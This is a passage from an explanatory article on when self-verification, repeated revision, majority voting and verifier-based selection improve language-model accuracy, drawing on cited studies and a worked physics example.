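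The gap nearly vanished on trivia questions, where the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and filtering added less than a percentage point. A check that is simple in principle may also be too hard for a particular model. Checking a completed grid in a small sudoku puzzle is much easier than solving the puzzle, yet only the largest models benefited from filtering. It raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen mathematical solutions being checked in their training data, but not sudoku grids.

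### Recalling laws and deriving results

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem to contradict the trivia result in *The Future of Facts*. They distinguish the gap between recognising and recalling a fact (a factual gap) from the gap between checking and finding a solution (a computational gap). To study factual gaps, they taught eight open models 150 invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

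GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither recall nor recognise the least documented facts. They could recognise but not recall some better documented facts, and could do both with the best documented ones.

The two papers can both be right because they measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a right or wrong candidate answer to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had it judge its own answers. The ability to recognise a right answer doesn't help if none of the model's own attempts contain it. The mistakes that led the model to a wrong answer may also make it likely to accept that answer.

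Neither paper tested physics, but solving a physics problem usually involves both recalling laws and deriving results from them. If a model can recognise the right law but not recall it, showing it several candidate laws might help where asking it to check its work doesn't. The gain may be small, though, since in the *Physics Reasoner* experiment, adding a formula set without other changes helped GPT-3.5 solve only one more problem out of 73.

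Derivations offer more ways to check an answer. For example, substituting a proposed solution back into an equation of motion is often much easier than solving the equation. Like other consistency checks, though, this would not reveal that the equation itself was the wrong one to use.

A verifier may also approve a solution based on outdated knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both as correct.

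### Where repeated revision leads

With a constant right-to-wrong rate r and wrong-to-right rate w, accuracy settles at w/(w + r), as noted earlier, wherever it starts. Calling this limit L and the initial accuracy a₀, the accuracy after n rounds is

aₙ = L + (1 − r − w)ⁿ(a₀ − L)

With r = 0.1 and w = 0.3, the limit is 0.75 and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to it.

| Initial accuracy | After one round | After two | After three | Limit |
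|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

A single revision raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below this limit, because (1 − a)w is greater than ar exactly when a is less than w/(w + r). If the rates are constant and the first round lowers accuracy, further rounds will lower it more.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and tests it on eight models and eight datasets. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round, in which they simply asked the question again, and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured values. In another test, they chose the first answers so that Llama 3 8B started at accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its final accuracy was about the same regardless of where it started.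 But the models were mostly small or from the GPT-4 generation, and the paper leaves further tests on multi-step reasoning and external feedback to later work.

Constant rates are less plausible when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers are to questions where revision succeeds 60% of the time, and the other half are to questions where it never succeeds. Revision then repairs 30% of the wrong answers in the first round but only 17% of the remaining ones in the second, because most of those are to questions where revision never succeeds.

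In Li's experiment with three older models, the first-round repair rate was a fairly good guide to the results after three rounds for two models and a poor one for the third. If that rate had stayed constant, GPT-3.5 would have repaired about 61% of its errors (68% reported), Claude 3 Haiku 64% (61% reported) and DeepSeek-Chat 42% (20% reported). However, DeepSeek had only 30 errors.

What happened in earlier rounds can also matter. In *BiVerify* (2026), 288 mathematics answers that were initially wrong became right at some point during repeated checks, and 261 of them were right at the end. On tasks that required text of an exact length, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found that a model that had started repeating its outputs by the fourth revision was less likely to succeed later. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), revisions after the first brought almost no improvement.

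Reitich found that rates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems could give poor predictions for a different mix of problems, and that separate rates for each difficulty level gave better predictions on average. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of the 357 programs that had originally passed, and 100 of them when the revision prompt also included material written by another model.

### Refining only the hard problems

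One way to avoid spoiling right answers is to revise only when the first attempts look unreliable. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICORE*, developed an early version of this approach for mathematics:

1. The model writes 40 solutions, and two reward models score them. One scores whole solutions and the other scores steps.
2. The software treats a problem as hard if the most common answer has a below-average score and no answer clearly stands out. For other problems, it takes a vote weighted by the scores.
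3. On hard problems, the model uses the step scores to write a critique of each solution, then rewrites the solution.
4. The whole-solution scorer ranks the 40 old and 40 new solutions together, and the software keeps the best 40 for a weighted vote. It repeats the process if the problem still looks hard.

With Llama 3 8B, one round of refinement gave these results.

| Method | MATH (%) | MMLU mathematics (%) |
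|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 120 solutions | 40.6 | 63.0 |
| Best-of-120 selection | 41.4 | 62.6 |
| Weighted vote, no refinement | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Refining every problem | 38.8 | 60.9 |
| Refining only hard problems | 46.0 | 67.3 |

Selective refinement clearly beat refining everything. It also beat the plain vote by 5.4 points on MATH, but the weighted vote alone gained 3.4 of those points. Feedback quality also mattered. Replacing the step scores with random numbers lowered accuracy on MATH to 43.8%, about the same as with no refinement.

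MAGICORE used about 55 solutions per problem on average, compared with 120 for the plain vote. This count leaves out the compute used by the critiques and the reward models, so it doesn't show that MAGICORE is more accurate than the vote for the same compute.

### Predicting whether a revision will help

A simpler rule is to predict from the first answer whether revising it will help. Zhang's study of 29 open-weight models used a small trained classifier, called a gate, to decide whether to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence. The study compared the gate with always keeping the first answer and always revising it.

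| Model and task | Keep (%) | Always revise (%) | Gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes/no reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school arithmetic | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and effect | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, grade-school arithmetic | 10.2 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

The best policy depends on the task. Always revising is a poor default, since it lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, but a gate that blocks some revisions isn't reliably better. The gate kept useful revisions and blocked harmful ones on reading questions, but on questions about cause and effect it blocked revisions that would have added 28 points.

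These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on. The study also doesn't compare the gate with a majority vote. The gate's main practical advantage is that it runs before the model writes a revision, so keeping the first answer saves that computation.

Another rule is to write the revision first and accept it only if a verifier scores it above the old answer. Suppose that, when exactly one of the two answers is right, the verifier picks it with probability c. The spoiling rate then falls from r to r(1 − c), and the repair rate falls from w to wc. With r = 0.1, w = 0.3 and c = 0.8, they become 0.02 and 0.24. A model that starts at 80% accuracy would rise to 83% under this rule, but would fall to 78% if it accepted every revision. A verifier that chose at random would halve both rates, so accuracy would change more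 slowly over repeated revisions but approach the same limit. MAGICORE's ranking of old and new solutions is a version of this rule, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

### Revising or sampling at equal cost

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, gave revision and voting the same amount of computation. Their software revises several answers with a fixed prompt at temperature zero. If a revision is identical to its input, revising it again can't change anything, so the software stops working on that answer and samples a new one. It then selects the final answer by majority vote.

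With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the largest budget, this method matched a plain majority vote on three of five hard mathematics benchmarks and did worse on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. It collected only about a sixth as many votes because revisions used part of the budget. On a sample of MATH problems, it was as accurate as voting and faster, taking a median of 79 seconds per question compared with 177.

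Across models and benchmarks, whether the method beat voting depended on net repair, which is the number of repaired answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of revisions. The method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when net repair was above 0.25%, but scored 8.7 points below voting when it was negative. Revising answers without measuring whether it helps can therefore lose much more accuracy than it gains. Two of the method's largest wins, of 7 and 14.5 points, came from revision putting answers in the required format, not from better reasoning.

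Other rules for dividing the budget had mixed results:

- **Stop once the final answer is unchanged.** This did 2.2 points better than waiting for identical text on one benchmark, and about the same on two others.
- **Stop when the model's confidence singles out one answer.** This used about half the computation but was 1.2 to 9.5 points less accurate.
- **Keep revising with random sampling.** Accuracy on MATH fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew, because revisions spoiled more answers than they repaired.

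Bilal and colleagues tested their method with small models on mathematics and on logic puzzles. On the logic puzzles, voting beat their method with every model, by up to 20.4 points.

### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

If the model is going to sample again, someone has to decide how many answers to generate and how much to spend on checking them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, developed a planning method called SPLIT for this decision. It doesn't include revision. For one problem, one model and N answers, the probability of submitting a right answer is

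success = pt/s × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The first factor is the ceiling set by false positives. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. If it accepts several, the software picks one at random, and if it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure.

The table shows this formula's results for a model that is right 30% of the time, with the two verifiers from the earlier example of the ceiling.

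| Answers sampled | Lenient check (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) | Strict check (t = 0.45, f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
| 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 77% | 67% |
| 16 | 79% | 87% |

With only one answer, it is best to submit it unchecked, which succeeds 30% of the time. The lenient check works best with two to eight answers. With 16, its success rate is close to its maximum, and the strict check does better.

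Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, submitting every attempt fixed 32.5% of bugs, while submitting only those a language-model verifier approved fixed 25.1%. SPLIT selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. These scores count a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so checking a single attempt can still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm.

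A realistic plan also has to allow for mistakes that go together, in three ways:

- **Some problems are much harder than others.** Llama 3 8B solved a set of MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of them.
- **Different models fail on the same problems.** Adding a second model to this one should have gained five points if their failures were unrelated, but it gained 1.6.
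- **Different judges accept the same mistakes.** At least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500.

The third kind determines whether repeated checking is worthwhile. A majority vote among judges raises the ceiling only if it lowers f/t, the rate of accepting wrong answers divided by the rate of accepting right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four answers and 4.8 points with 64. The SymPy verifier's ten gradings per solution would help only if they also lowered f/t.

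To use SPLIT, a developer collects a pilot set of problems with known answers, several attempts at each, and the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT estimates the error rates and their correlations from these, then chooses the plan with the highest predicted success. The next table shows how far its choices fell short of the best possible plan, on average, on new problems where each judge call cost as much as writing an answer.

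| Rule | MATH-500 (points lost) | GPQA (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all the allocation tests, including programming, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it on at least one test. Always using the strongest model scored about 12 points below the best plan on MATH, because small budgets weren't enough for even one of its answers. Some tests used simulated verifiers, and the best version of SPLIT varied between tasks.

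It is generally better to sample more answers while the verifier makes few false positives, and to improve the verifier once accuracy nears its ceiling. More calls to the same judges help only if their mistakes differ. The pilot must use problems like the later ones, and the developer should repeat it after changing models because the false positive rate can vary between them. On one set of programming tests, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o.

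### A decision for the shells problem

The two-shell problem can show how these considerations combine. The rates below are hypothetical. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the correct field, 25,000 newtons per coulomb, and every wrong attempt gives 37,500 by including the outer shell.

We also assume that a generic request to check the answer makes 10% of right answers wrong and corrects 10% of wrong ones, because the model checks with the same mistaken rule. A physics check instead examines which charges lie inside the 12 cm radius. It accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When the model revises the rejected answers, it makes half of the right ones wrong and corrects 70% of the wrong ones.

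| Choice | Model calls | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 1 | 40% |
| Generic revision | 3 | 42% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 5 | 32% |
| Physics check, then a fresh attempt if rejected | 2 or 3 | 57% |
| Physics check, then revision if rejected | 2 or 3 | 72% |
| Three answers, each with a physics check | 6 | 64% |

Under these assumptions, the best choice is to run the physics check and revise the answer if it fails. Revising is better than sampling again here only because the critique is informative. If revision fixed fewer than about 40% of the wrong answers the check rejected, sampling again would be better.

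When a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of a correct vote shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. A rule for when to stop sampling doesn't solve this problem. The rule in *BARS* (2026) can also refuse to answer, but its confidence can be just as high for a common wrong answer as for a right one.

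The decision changes for a stronger model. Together, the physics check and revision turn a right answer wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and a wrong answer right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. They break even at an initial accuracy of 0.56/0.61, or about 92%. A model that starts at 95% would fall to 93%.

Whether a model with 95% accuracy should sample again depends on whether its mistakes vary between attempts. If each attempt at each problem has a 95% chance of success, a vote over five answers is right 99.9% of the time. If the model always solves the same 19 problems out of 20 and repeats the same mistake on the other one, voting changes nothing, so it is better to leave the answer alone.
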